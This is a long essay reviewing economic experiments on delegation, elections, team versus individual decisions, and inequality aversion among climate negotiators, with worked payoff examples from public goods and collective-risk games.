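A silent audience may affect cooperation. In 2007, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini had group members play two simple games while the rest of their group watched. These were the prisoner's dilemma and the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. İriş and colleagues summarise the result as more aggressive play by people under scrutiny. In an earlier version of their Korean paper, they also note that cooperation rose in the battle of the sexes. Insisting on one choice can help in that game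 because it makes it easier for the other player to see what to agree to. An audience may therefore raise cooperation when the parties mainly need to settle on one of several acceptable deals, and lower it when each is tempted to exploit the other. Both problems arise in the collective-risk game.

İriş and colleagues suggest that delegates follow the less generous constituent because they fear regret. A delegate who gives 60 dollars against a constituent's advice to give nothing has wasted the team's money if the group then misses its target. A delegate may also guess that the other three delegates have received similar notes and will give little. İriş and colleagues compare this with a 2015 lottery experiment by Bolton, Ockenfels and Stauf, in which people choosing for others responded to advice to play safe but not significantly to advice to take a risk.

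The comparison is imperfect because giving nothing isn't safe. At a 95% risk, a team that gives nothing keeps 17.4 dollars on average if the others give nothing either. A team that pays 60 in vain keeps 8.7, so a delegate can waste at most about nine dollars on average. If the group succeeds, every team keeps 60. İriş and colleagues call the low suggestions cautious in their discussion and a "risky gamble" in their conclusion. Delegates who follow such advice avoid being blamed for wasting money, but they expose their team to a much larger loss.

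### When one decision binds everyone

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) found the opposite effect in a public goods game without a target. Their groups had nine members, each with 100 tokens a round. Every token put in the common account returned 0.15 tokens to each member, or 1.35 in total. If everyone contributed everything, each member ended up with 135 tokens instead of 100, but contributing a token left the contributor 0.85 tokens worse off.

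For five rounds the members decided individually, and contributions fell from about 45% of their money to about 15%. Some groups continued this way, and by round 20 they gave about 1%. In the other groups, members elected an allocator at the start of every round. The allocator set each member's contribution separately, and nobody could refuse. Average contributions in these groups stayed above 85%.

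Talk alone did not have this effect. Groups that could chat before deciding individually began at a similarly high level but gave about 13% by round 20, which suggests that the members needed more than somebody to suggest a plan.

An allocator who made the other eight members give everything and gave nothing would have earned 220 tokens, while the others earned 120 each. Allocators did this in only 7% of rounds, partly because voters avoided people likely to do it. In 10 of 16 groups, voters first elected the member who had given most in the opening rounds. They also re-elected only 30% of allocators who exempted themselves, compared with 93% of those who made everybody contribute in full.

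Elections protected minorities less. In one group the allocator proposed over chat that five members give nothing and the other four give everything, which would secure the allocator's re-election by five votes to four. Four members agreed. The five earned 160 tokens a round, and the four earned 60, much less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Allocators who favoured a majority in this way won the next election 60% of the time.

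*Providing global public goods* (Kocher, Tan and Yu, 2014) resembled international politics more closely because each delegate decided for only part of the group. In Munich, 126 students played in groups of nine, each made up of three smaller groups of three. When the smaller groups elected delegates, each delegate set the contributions of three people and played against two other delegates. Members gave 48.3% of their money on average with delegates, compared with 9.6% when they decided individually. Contributions under delegation fell from about 60% at the start to about 35% by the last round.

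The effect was large in Pittsburgh and smaller in Munich because only the Pittsburgh allocator controlled enough people for each of them to profit from giving. Suppose the experimenter multiplies the common account by k and divides it among n people, and a single decision makes m of them give one token each. Each of the m gives up one token and gets back km/n, so they gain only if m is greater than n/k. In Pittsburgh n/k is 6.7, so at least seven people had to give, and the allocator controlled nine. In Munich n/k is 6, and each delegate controlled three. If a Munich delegate made all three constituents give a token, each had a net loss of half a token, compared with five sixths for a person deciding individually.

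The Korean experiment removed this advantage by design. There were four decision-makers whether the teams had one member or three, and each team received the same share of the benefit either way. The comparison therefore isolates how acting for others affects a person's decisions, as does the German comparison between six players and six representatives. If İriş and colleagues had compared four delegates with twelve people who each decided alone, delegation might have looked better, because fewer people would have had to coordinate.

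İriş and colleagues had expected the target to favour delegates, because someone who knows what constituents want should be able to steer a game with a good and a bad equilibrium towards the good one. But the hard part is guessing what the other teams will do, and a delegate's own constituents know no more about that than the delegate does. All teams, including one-member teams, could already announce their intentions before each decision, and the researchers found no effect of these announcements on contributions.

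Delegation also depends on members staying under the allocator's authority. In a further experiment by Hamman and colleagues, members chose each round whether to accept that authority. Those who opted out chose their own contributions and still shared the benefits. A selfish member should opt out and give nothing, and without communication most did, so groups gave only 11.4%. When members could chat first, contributions rose to 60%, though only three of the six groups gave in full most of the time. States are more like these members than like the nine who could not opt out, because an election abroad cannot force a state into a treaty.

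Elections may also raise cooperation without changing incentives. *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* compared rules that a group's leader had chosen with identical rules imposed from outside. People cooperated more under the leader's rules, but only if they had elected the leader. The effect was especially strong among people who hadn't wanted the rule. This may help a government carry out a treaty at home, but foreigners had no vote, so they don't have this reason to comply.

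### What re-election rewards

Re-election worked against selfish leaders in Pittsburgh, but in Munich it seems to have worked against generous ones too. Voters in Munich favoured generosity at first, and 19 of 24 groups began by electing the member who had contributed most when people decided individually. Incumbents later had a large advantage, but it shrank the more their group had given compared with the other two groups. It also shrank when incumbents had made their constituents pay more than they paid themselves.

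Delegates accordingly made all three members contribute the same amount in 85% of decisions. Many had been less considerate earlier in the session, when a lottery decided whose division of the burden counted and nobody could vote them out. Delegates who had spared only themselves in that part later made 189 decisions while re-election was still possible, and they treated everyone equally in 164 of them.

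This fairness towards constituents kept contributions lower than pure selfishness would have. A purely selfish delegate would have forced the other two members to give everything, because each of their tokens returned a sixth of a token to the delegate at no expense. Had every delegate done so, the nine members would have given two thirds of their money, well above the actual 48.3%. Delegates who shared the burden equally had to give as much as their constituents, and most of them chose a moderate amount.

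If a group had given more than the average of all three, its delegate usually cut contributions in the next round. If it had given less, the delegate usually raised them, but by a smaller amount. Kocher and colleagues interpret this as a downward spiral, driven by delegates who worry about re-election and by differences in generosity between groups. The evidence for the role of elections is weak. Contributions also fall in public goods games without elections, including those Kocher and colleagues ran. Three of the eight groups of nine did much worse than the rest, yet their members voted in much the same way. These three differed in that their delegates gave little from early on and did not give more after learning that they had given less than the other delegates. A version in which delegates serve for the whole game would show whether the prospect of an election speeds the decline.

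Korean delegates gave less when constituents were present, even though they faced no election. Re-election can therefore hardly be the only way constituents influence a delegate.

### Sending a reluctant negotiator

The voters in Munich punished generosity after other groups had taken advantage of it. Economic theory predicts a more calculated choice, called strategic delegation, in which voters get a better deal by choosing a representative who cares less about the common good than they do. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) gives a simple model of this.

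Suppose two countries can reduce pollution, and every unit either one contributes is worth 10 to each country. Contributing x units costs a country x²/2, so after x units, the next one costs about x. A country that acts alone stops when the next unit costs 10. Both countries then contribute 10 units, and each gets 20 × 10 − 50 = 150.

When the two countries negotiate instead, and their negotiators share their voters' preferences, the negotiators count what each unit is worth to both countries together, which is 20. They agree on 20 units each, and each country gets 40 × 10 − 200 = 200.

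But suppose country A's voters send a negotiator who dislikes contributing, and to whom each unit seems to cost 10 more than it does. The next unit then seems to cost x + 10, which reaches 20 when x is 10. The treaty that suits the two negotiators best now has A contribute 10 units and B 20. A's voters, who bear only the real costs, get 30 × 10 − 50 = 250, and B's voters get 30 × 10 − 200 = 100. If B also sends a reluctant negotiator, both countries contribute 10 units.

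| | B sends a like-minded negotiator | B sends a reluctant negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a like-minded negotiator | 200 for A, 200 for B | 100 for A, 250 for B |
| A sends a reluctant negotiator | 250 for A, 100 for B | 150 for A, 150 for B |

Whatever B does, A's voters gain 50 by sending the reluctant negotiator, and the same is true for B's voters. Both countries therefore end up with 150, which is what they would have had without a treaty. The negotiators cooperate, but the voters' choice of negotiators has already cancelled the benefit.

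Harstad points out that this exact cancellation is specific to the model. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, found a similarly bleak result for pollution that harms every country wherever it comes from. In their model, voters elect politicians who ignore the environment, and the agreement achieves nothing. Voters can even be better off when governments cannot negotiate, because they then have less reason to elect such politicians.

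The effect of delegation also depends on the form of the agreement. Habla and Winkler (2018), in *Strategic delegation and international permit markets*, studied two countries that may link their markets for emission permits. Each country chooses an agent who shares its preferences if the markets stay separate, but one who cares less about environmental damage if they are linked. This makes linking less attractive.

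Strategic delegation need not ruin a treaty. In a model with two unequal countries and no payments between them, Altamirano Cabrera (2008) found that one country elects a government greener than its median voter and the other elects a less green one, but their agreement still cuts pollution by more than no agreement would. Spycher and Winkler found that the effect of delegation depends on when countries choose their agents. When countries chose them only after joining an agreement, delegation cancelled the gains from attracting more members with a less ambitious agreement. When the agents themselves decided whether to join, the countries could reach the best outcome for their voters.

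Harstad adds a reason to appoint someone greener than the voters. A country that would be tempted to break its promises can leave compliance to an official who finds it less costly to contribute. Other countries then have more reason to believe the promise, and may offer more in return. Although a reluctant negotiator gets a country better terms, other countries are less likely to trust it to keep them if a reluctant official is in charge of compliance.

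### Do voters choose delegates this way?

In the collective-risk game, voters have an obvious reason to elect a delegate who gives nothing, because the other teams gain by making up the difference. Under the Korean rules with a 95% risk, the other three teams would each pay 80 dollars and keep 40, while the delegate's own team would keep 120. But if two teams send such delegates, the other two do better not to make up the difference, and all four teams probably lose most of their money.

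In a public goods game without a target, a stubborn delegate has no such leverage over the others. Selfish opponents give nothing whichever delegate they face. The delegates in Munich tended to cut their contributions when other groups gave less, and a stingy delegate leads opponents like them to give less too. Whether voters can gain from sending a stingy delegate therefore depends on the type of game.

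To show strategic delegation, an experiment would have to find that voters prefer a delegate less generous than themselves because they expect that choice to affect the other side. None of the experiments described so far shows both the preference and the reason. İriş and colleagues consider strategic delegation unlikely to explain their results. Delegates with and without an audience were elected in the same way, so the election can't explain why those with an audience gave less. Voters also had little information about their teammates, whose intentions they had seen only in a practice round with a 55% risk and an uncertain target, where giving nothing was the best policy for everybody.

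Voters in the first Munich elections had to worry about their own delegate, who could make them pay while personally contributing nothing. A generous delegate was therefore the safer choice whatever the other groups did, which may explain why generous candidates won even though this seems to contradict the theory. In the German climate game, where constituents shared everything equally, some fair voters did choose selfish candidates, but they may only have been rewarding whoever had earned them more, without considering how other groups would respond.

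İriş and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy that used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers earned more when they acted through a delegate. This suggests that delegating can be an advantage, as the theory assumes, but the proposers were individuals who did not have to elect anyone.

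A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether voters delegate strategically. Researchers could show voters how generous each candidate had been in earlier games and have them elect a delegate twice, once when the other side will learn the winner's record and once when it won't. A delegate gains nothing from being stubborn if the other side doesn't know about it. If voters chose less generous delegates only when the other side would know, strategic delegation would be the natural explanation. If they chose the same people both times, they would probably be voting for somebody like themselves.

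### Elected and random delegates in unequal teams

Neither the German nor the Korean experiment compared elected delegates with random ones throughout, so neither can isolate the effect of elections themselves. Xie and Zhang (2026) make this comparison in *Delegation and Endowment Heterogeneity in a Threshold Public Goods Game*. As in the Korean experiment, four teams of three try to reach a target. In some sessions, the members of each team announce what they would give and then elect a delegate. In others, a computer picks one at random. They also vary wealth. Either all four teams have the same endowment, or two are rich and two are poor, with the same total.

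Earlier experiments without delegates found mixed effects of unequal wealth. In Tavoni and colleagues' 2011 experiment, unequal groups without announcements succeeded less often than equal ones. Waichman (2019) found no significant difference in success when only endowments were unequal, and more success when players stood to lose unequal amounts. Elections could make inequality harder to deal with if poor teams elect delegates who insist that the rich pay more, while rich teams elect delegates who insist on equal shares. Elections could also help if announcements before the vote reveal candidates who are willing to pay according to their means.

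Xie and Zhang registered the experiment in March 2026 and planned to finish collecting data by the end of May. Neither the registration nor their 2026 conference abstract reports results. The plan calls for 200 to 250 participants in sessions of 12, with four or five sessions for each combination of wealth and selection method. Because the same 12 people keep meeting in newly drawn teams, each session counts as one independent observation, and the experiment is likely to detect only large differences. Delegates also can't build up a record with the same constituents, because the teams change every round. All versions use delegates, so the experiment can show whether elected delegates give more or less than randomly chosen ones, but not whether either kind gives less than people who play for themselves.

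## Do teams decide differently from individuals?

The delegates in Korea and Munich decided individually, even when constituents were sending them notes. Countries more often set their negotiating positions through discussions in which several officials have to agree. Experiments on joint decisions have mostly found that teams pursue their own interests more consistently than individuals do. This tends to make teams less cooperative in one-off encounters. When the same parties meet repeatedly, teams have sometimes cooperated as much as individuals or more, because a self-interested player then has a reason to keep the others willing to cooperate.

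In some experiments on teams, one person still makes each decision. İriş and colleagues used "team" for three people whose elected delegate decided alone. In other experiments, people decide alone and for themselves after researchers remind them which group they belong to. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments with such reminders separately from those in which a group decides together. Group loyalty can change what a person wants, but people are forced to argue, vote or give way only when they must reach a joint decision.

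### Groups in the prisoner's dilemma

In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler compared pairs of individuals with pairs of groups in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that the groups defected more. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons from games in which the two sides' interests partly conflict, and confirmed that groups are generally more competitive than individuals. The gap was larger when members had to reach a group decision than when each decided individually, so deciding jointly adds to the effect of belonging to a group. The gap was also larger when the two sides could talk freely and when their interests conflicted sharply, and smaller when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate.

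Wildschut and colleagues attribute the gap to fear and greed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a frightened player defects to avoid getting nothing and a greedy one defects to get 5 points instead of 3, so defecting doesn't reveal the motive. Insko, Schopler and colleagues therefore added an option to withdraw for a moderate number of points, say 2. A player who expects the other side to defect should now withdraw, since defecting would bring only 1 point. Anyone who still defects is presumably hoping that the other side will cooperate. Using such games, the researchers found evidence of both motives in groups.

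Members of a group can also stay anonymous. The other side sees that the group defected but not who wanted to, so no member has to feel personally responsible. In 1995 Schopler and colleagues reported that the gap between groups and individuals shrank when group members were identifiable. Treaty delegations are only partly anonymous, because their counterparts know the lead negotiators by name but may never learn who argued for what in the capital.

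Team members may also make it easier for one another to exploit a partner. A person deciding alone has to justify it alone, but in a team, a colleague who suggests taking the 5 points makes it feel acceptable, or even like a duty to the others. This explanation is hard to isolate because defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma earns more points whatever the other side does. The colleague may be making defection feel acceptable or simply giving a correct argument for it.

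### More selfish, or better at reasoning?

*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews 25 years of experiments with many different games and concludes that groups behave more like the rational, selfish players of game theory than individuals do. Charness and Sutter reach much the same conclusion and give three reasons, which are that team members pool what they know, think more carefully about how the other side will react, and pay more attention to payoffs than to fairness.

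Some games help to distinguish better reasoning from greater selfishness. In the "beauty contest", everybody picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. Generosity plays no part, so a team can only have an advantage in reasoning. Kocher and Sutter found in 2005 that groups did no better than individuals in the first round but did better in later rounds.

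The ultimatum game separates self-interest from the wish to beat an opponent. If a proposer offers 20 euros out of 100 and the responder refuses, the responder loses 20 euros and the proposer loses 80. A group that mainly wanted to come out ahead would therefore refuse such offers more often than an individual would. In 1998 Bornstein and Yaniv found that groups offered less than individuals did and were also willing to accept less. Their willingness to accept less suggests that they cared more about their own money than about how much the other side got.

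There are exceptions. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Cason and Mui found in 1997 that the more generous member had the greater influence on two-person teams in this game. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter repeated the experiment in 2009 with teams of three who did not meet face to face. Their teams were more selfish than individuals, and the most selfish member had the most influence. In an auction experiment, Cox and Hayne found that extra information about an item's value made bids less rational, more so for teams than for individuals.

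### Shared resources and public goods

Many of these games have only two sides, and most have no common account, but negotiators over fisheries or the climate have to manage something that several parties share. In *The tragedy of the commons revisited*, Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans (2009) compared how individuals and groups of three harvested from a common pool over time.

People may manage such a pool badly because they are short-sighted or because they are competing with each other, and the two can look the same from outside. Suppose a pond holds 60 fish, and the number doubles if everybody waits a year. A sole owner who takes all 60 at once is short-sighted, because waiting would bring 120. If three people share the pond, each gets 40 by waiting, but whoever empties it first gets 60. Emptying the shared pond may therefore be a mistake or a calculated move against the other two.

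Gillet and colleagues had individuals and groups each manage a resource alone and share one with others. According to the working-paper version of *The tragedy of the commons revisited*, groups were less short-sighted than individuals but more competitive when they shared a resource. The competitiveness had the stronger effect, so groups managed the shared resource less efficiently overall.

In the published article, Gillet and colleagues also found that the decision rule mattered. Groups that had to agree unanimously at first managed the shared pool more efficiently than individuals did, but rapidly became more competitive as they repeated the game. In groups that decided by majority, the researchers traced overuse of the pool to the member with the middle preference, who abandoned her original plan in the early periods when the pool was shrinking. That looks more like a reaction to other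 people's greed than greed of her own.

Teams have looked better in public goods games. For *Teams Punish Less* (2013), Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues recruited 280 students at the University of Mannheim. The game had four players, each a person or a team of three, and each received 20 tokens a round. Every token in the common account returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing one token cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group a net 0.6. The researchers tripled a team's earnings before dividing them among its members, so each member had the same stake as a person playing alone.

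Team members could not talk to each other. Each typed in a proposed contribution, all three saw the proposals, and they tried again until enough proposals matched. Some teams needed two identical proposals and others needed all three. A team that had not agreed after ten attempts earned nothing that round, and the computer copied another team's decision for it.

After ten rounds, the researchers formed new teams and added a punishment stage. A player could now spend up to 5 tokens to punish each of the others, and each token spent destroyed 3 of the target's tokens. The table gives averages per round, in tokens.

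| Who decided | Contribution without punishment | Earnings without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Spent on punishing | Earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 7.56 | 24.54 | 14.89 | 1.11 | 24.51 |
| Teams, majority rule | 8.98 | 25.39 | 14.95 | 0.59 | 26.62 |
| Teams, unanimity rule | 9.76 | 25.24 | 16.24 | 0.53 | 27.27 |

Without punishment, teams gave about 1.8 tokens more than individuals, although Auerswald and colleagues had expected them to give less. The difference was 1.5 tokens after allowing for how generous the team members had been in an earlier one-off game. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, and only ten groups of individuals provided the comparison. The published version, *Teams in a public goods experiment with punishment* (Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), reports only that teams under the unanimity rule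 gave slightly more than individuals. The safest reading is that forming teams did not reduce cooperation in this game, which is still quite striking given how many earlier experiments found groups more selfish.

One possible reason is that people wanted to look generous to their teammates. They could do so without giving up any tokens, because a first proposal wasn't binding until somebody matched it. Team members opened with proposals of 12.3 tokens on average, compared with 9.3 in the one-off game. But most of that rise probably wasn't due to having teammates, since people playing alone also gave 11.1 tokens in the first round of the repeated game. Having teammates can therefore explain at most the remaining 1.2 tokens.

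### Repetition and punishment

In a public goods game with a fixed number of rounds, a selfish player may have good reason to contribute early on. Under the Mannheim rules, a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 tokens, but recovers the loss if the contribution leads the other three players to give a total of at least 1.5 tokens more in later rounds. In the last round, selfish players should stop giving because there are no later contributions to influence.

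Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Strategic thinking in public goods games with teams*, found that two-person teams that could chat before each decision contributed similar amounts to individuals overall, but started higher and cut their contributions more sharply towards the end. In their chats, the teams often discussed how a contribution would affect the other players later. They also did some backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the ones before it, but didn't take it very far. If they had, they would have concluded that nobody gives in the last round, that early generosity therefore can't influence the last round, and so on back to the beginning. Some of the chats also showed that people had not understood the game.

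This argument against cooperating starts from a known last round, so it doesn't apply when nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, there is a fixed chance, d, of another round after each one. Against an opponent who cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good, steady cooperation earns an average total of 3/(1 − d) points. Defecting at once earns 5 points and then 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if d is 50% or more. A team that reasons clearly and cares only about its own earnings should then cooperate, as long as it trusts the other side to do the same.

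The blog Healthcare Economist describes an experiment in which Cooper and Kagel (2023) had two-person teams and individuals play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end. Teams learned to cooperate faster and cooperated more stably. The rise in cooperation came mainly from teams that cooperated first in the hope that their opponents would follow. Fear would have kept them from taking that risk, so the psychologists' account of groups can't apply to every kind of game. The teams' discussions also suggested that they were improvising rather than following a fixed strategy. States deal with one another indefinitely, so their situation is probably closer to this game than to a single encounter. A treaty to prevent an irreversible loss resembles both, because the parties can't undo the loss in later rounds.

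In Mannheim, individuals contributed twice as much once they could punish, but earned no more than before. The extra contributions were worth about 4.4 tokens per player per round, but punishment cost about the same, 1.1 tokens for the punisher and 3.3 for the person punished. Teams spent half as much on punishing and contributed at least as much, so they had a net gain of about 1.6 tokens. Part of this gain may come from experience, because the same people always played without punishment first.

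Auerswald and colleagues first took the teams' restraint as a sign of greater rationality. In 2018 they suggested a simpler explanation, that coordination filters out extreme wishes to punish. If one person in three wants to punish a particular player and nobody persuades anyone, individuals will punish a third of the time. A team of three equally rational people will have a majority for punishment 26% of the time and unanimous support only 4% of the time. The filter was even stricter in Mannheim, because teammates had to propose identical punishments for all three opponents. Unanimity teams also engaged less often in "antisocial" punishment, which usually means punishing people who have contributed generously.

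Teams do not always punish less than individuals. In an experiment where players voted on how to deal with free-riders, teams chose fines high enough to deter free-riding much more often than individuals did. When groups chose instead to let members punish each other, teams punished low contributors more often than individuals did. Teams also sustained cooperation better under either system. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), players could punish each other and retaliate against punishment. This had modest effects on cooperation, both for individuals and for three-person teams who discussed their decisions. Little other team research on public goods seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Sanctions between states can also provoke retaliation, so the high earnings of the Mannheim teams probably overstate what punishment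 can achieve.

### How a team turns three opinions into one

The same three people can make very different decisions depending on how they have to decide. Suppose the members of one team would ideally contribute 0, 15 and 18 tokens, and those of another 0, 3 and 18. Each member prefers a number closer to their own ideal.

| Who decides | Ideals of 0, 15 and 18 | Ideals of 0, 3 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
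| Three individuals, on average | 11 | 7 |
| A majority | 15 | 3 |
| A leader | 0, 15 or 18 | 0, 3 or 18 |
| All three, if everybody gives way equally | 11 | 7 |
| All three, if the lowest refuses to move | 0 | 0 |

Under majority rule, a team chooses what its middle member prefers. In the first team, two people prefer 15 to anything lower and two prefer it to anything higher. The team therefore gives more than its members would give on average if they played alone, while the second team gives less. Majority rule raises cooperation in some teams and lowers it in others, depending on whether the middle member's preference is above or below the team's average. In Mannheim the middle preference was 10 tokens and the average was 9.3, so this effect is probably too small to explain all of the extra tokens that teams gave compared with individuals.

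If a leader decides for the team, its contribution depends on who the leader is. Choosing the leader by lottery would produce the same average contribution as three people playing alone, but with more variation between teams. Electing the leader would change the average, because voters do not choose at random. A leader who listens to the others before deciding is in much the same position as a Korean delegate with notes from two constituents, who may have paid more attention to the lower figure.

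Under unanimity, the result depends on what happens if members cannot agree. If the other three Mannheim teams each gave 10 tokens, a team that also gave 10 earned 26, and a team that gave nothing earned 32. A team that could not agree earned nothing. A selfish member who refused to compromise to the end would therefore gain on average only if the chance of the others yielding was above 81%. The others faced a similar loss if they held out, so the rule favoured neither side, and teams settled in all but 15 of 1,600 decisions about contributions. Without punishment, teams needed an average of 3.9 attempts to agree under unanimity, compared with 1.6 under majority rule. Agreement was easier because most people proposed 0, 10 or 20.

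Deadlock still reduced earnings. Without punishment, unanimity teams contributed more than majority teams but earned slightly less. Based on their contributions alone, unanimity teams should have earned an average of 25.9 tokens, but they earned 25.3. About ten failures to agree would explain the gap.

A real delegation that can't agree usually keeps its existing position, which may be to offer nothing. A veto therefore helps the member who wants to give least, because a deadlock gives that member exactly what they want. A ministry that wants a treaty can't use a veto this way, because its refusal doesn't produce one. The modest advantage of unanimity in Mannheim therefore probably depends on a rule that governments rarely have. If an agreement is already in force and leaving it requires everyone's consent, a veto protects cooperation instead.

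### Do groups correct their members' biases?

For a delegation to be wiser than its members, discussion has to correct their mistakes. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether it does in three large experiments on foreign-policy decisions. They studied errors of judgement that tend to make people favour tougher policies. People often think less of a proposal because an adversary made it (reactive devaluation), and they tend to assume that somebody who caused harm did so on purpose. People also take risks to avoid losses. For example, many prefer a certain 50 euros to an even chance of winning 100, but prefer an even chance of losing 100 to a certain loss of 50.

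Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Groups with a hierarchy did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

This can be consistent with the finding that teams reason better, because the tasks differ. A member who has worked out the best move in a game can show the others the arithmetic, but can't prove in the same way that a rival government's offer is sincere. Voting also won't remove a bias that most members share. If 60% of people would reject a fair offer because of who made it, a randomly formed team of three will have a majority for rejecting it 65% of the time.

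Senior decision-makers may also be influenced by their colleagues' leanings more than one would expect. Kertzer (2022) presented evidence from 2,881 foreign policy discussions that US presidents held with their advisers during the Cold War, up to 1988. He and his co-authors estimated how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were, and argue that advisers' attitudes to the use of force influenced what the US did even though the president had the final say. However, presidents choose many of their own advisers, so having hawkish advisers can reflect a president's views as well as influence them.

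### Would teams avert the loss in a collective-risk game?

Nobody seems to have published a version of the collective-risk game in which teams reach joint decisions. The experiments in Germany and Korea, and the one Xie and Zhang have planned, all leave the final choice to a single delegate. Based on evidence from other games, any difference between teams and individuals probably depends on whether players know the target.

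When the risk of loss is 90%, cooperating is in a team's own interest as long as the others are likely to pay. Many groups in the 2008 experiment came close to the target and then failed, although a player could have gained by covering the gap. If half of all people can work this out, a team of three has an 87.5% chance of including at least one who can, and that person can show their teammates the figures. Teams that care mainly about their own money should also be less likely than individuals to refuse out of anger at a free-rider. They might still give nothing out of fear, but only if they thought the others were very unlikely to contribute.

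When the target is uncertain, better reasoning may reduce cooperation. In the Australian experiment, groups that did not know the target gave far more than purely self-interested players would have. Teams that acted closer to self-interest would presumably give less than those individuals did, so uncertainty would damage cooperation between delegations more than it did between students. Researchers could test this by running both versions of the Australian game with teams of three, ideally counting a deadlock as an offer of nothing for some teams.

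## How have real climate negotiators behaved in experiments?

Almost all the players so far have been students, whether they acted alone, for constituents or in teams. A few researchers have instead recruited people who attend the UN climate talks. Such participants, who hold or have held real decision-making power, are known as an elite sample. They seem to care more about equal shares than students do, and they hold on to their own views more firmly when they see scientific forecasts. Most of them dislike unknown odds, as most students do.

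The negotiators in these studies made private choices about money, judged probabilities or answered a survey. They did not play a public goods game or a collective-risk game with one another in any of them. We can therefore learn from the results whether negotiators have preferences and beliefs that would help a group cooperate, but not whether a group of negotiators would reach a target.

### Measuring a dislike of unequal shares

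For *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2007) invited 1,480 people who had been involved in climate negotiations to an online experiment, and 116 took part. About three quarters worked for national governments and 16% for universities or research institutes. Dannenberg and colleagues call them all policy-makers, although only 82 said they had attended a UN climate conference or a meeting of its subsidiary bodies, and some had only been observers.

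The experiment measured inequality aversion, the willingness to give up money to avoid having less than others or more than others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for it in 1999. For two people, it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

where x is a person's own money, y is the other person's, and U is how satisfied the first person is. The weight α shows how much the person minds having less, and β how much they mind having more. Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. For example, somebody with an α of 0.25 who gets 60 dollars while the other gets 140 is as satisfied as if both had got 40.

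Participants worked through two lists of 22 choices. Each row of the first list offered either 40 dollars for each person or a split of 200 dollars, in which the participant's own share fell from 100 dollars in the first row to 2 in the last. The choices were used to estimate α, the weight a participant puts on getting less than the other person. Suppose a participant accepts 66.60 dollars, which leaves 133.40 for the other person, but in the next row refuses 57 dollars and takes the equal 40. Accepting the first split means that 66.60 − 66.80α is at least 40, so α is at most 0.40. Refusing the second means that 57 − 86α is at most 40, so α is at least 0.20. Dannenberg and colleagues gave such a person the midpoint, 0.30.

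On the second list, participants could keep 200 dollars and leave the other person with nothing, or choose an equal amount for both. The equal amount rose from 0 to 210 dollars each. Someone who switches to the equal amount when it reaches 90 dollars has a β between 0.55 and 0.60.

For comparison, Dannenberg and colleagues used an almost identical experiment with 369 students. The amounts in the table follow from the formula for a person with the average weights.

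| | Average α | Smallest share of 200 dollars accepted | Average β | Equal amount as good as 200 for oneself and 0 for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-makers | 0.368 | 65 dollars | 0.590 | 82 dollars each |
| Students | 0.090 | 49 dollars | 0.355 | 129 dollars each |

The average α is misleading, because most policy-makers didn't mind having less than others. Of the 50 whose answers on both lists fit the formula, more than 60% had an α of zero. A minority with a strong dislike of having less pulled up the average. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people mind having less at least as much as having more, but this was true of only nine of the 50.

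### Are negotiators fairer than students?

The differences between policy-makers and students are much too large to be due to chance, but they may have nothing to do with negotiating. More than 60% of the students were studying economics or business, while only about 8% of the policy-makers had a degree in those fields, and earlier experiments had often found economists less generous than other people. About 69% of the students had taken part in laboratory experiments before. The two groups also differed so much in age and education that Dannenberg and colleagues could not test these explanations statistically.

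Being generous also cost participants little on average. Ten of the 114 people who finished the experiment were drawn by lot and paired up, and one choice by one member of each pair determined what both received. Any particular choice had about a one in a thousand chance of counting, so giving up 100 dollars in one choice cost 10 cents on average. The expected payment was 8.63 dollars, similar to the roughly 6 euros the students earned, but it mattered less to a government official than to a student.

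The response rate was only 8%, so the participants may not have been typical negotiators. People who care about fairness may have been more willing than others to spend half an hour on such questions. The analysis also excluded many participants because their answers didn't fit the formula. Only 62 people gave usable answers on the first list and 76 on the second. The 50 who gave usable answers on both lists included 21 of the 30 participants from the EU but only five of the 31 from Africa.

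Some of the excluded answers may not have been mistakes. A participant might choose 28.60 dollars for themselves and 171.40 for the other person over 40 dollars each, either out of generosity or because the unequal split is worth 200 dollars in total and the equal one only 80. But this choice implies a negative α, which the formula doesn't allow. If many people answered this way, excluding them exaggerated policy-makers' aversion to having less than others.

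Dannenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the wish for a larger total also affects choices in the second list. Somebody who cares only about how much the two people earn together will switch when the equal amount reaches about 100 dollars. This gives a β of about 0.5, close to the policy-makers' average, even if they don't mind inequality. The students had nearly the same lists, so the comparison still shows that these policy-makers were more willing to give up money for somebody else, though their reasons are less clear.

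### What inequality aversion would do to cooperation

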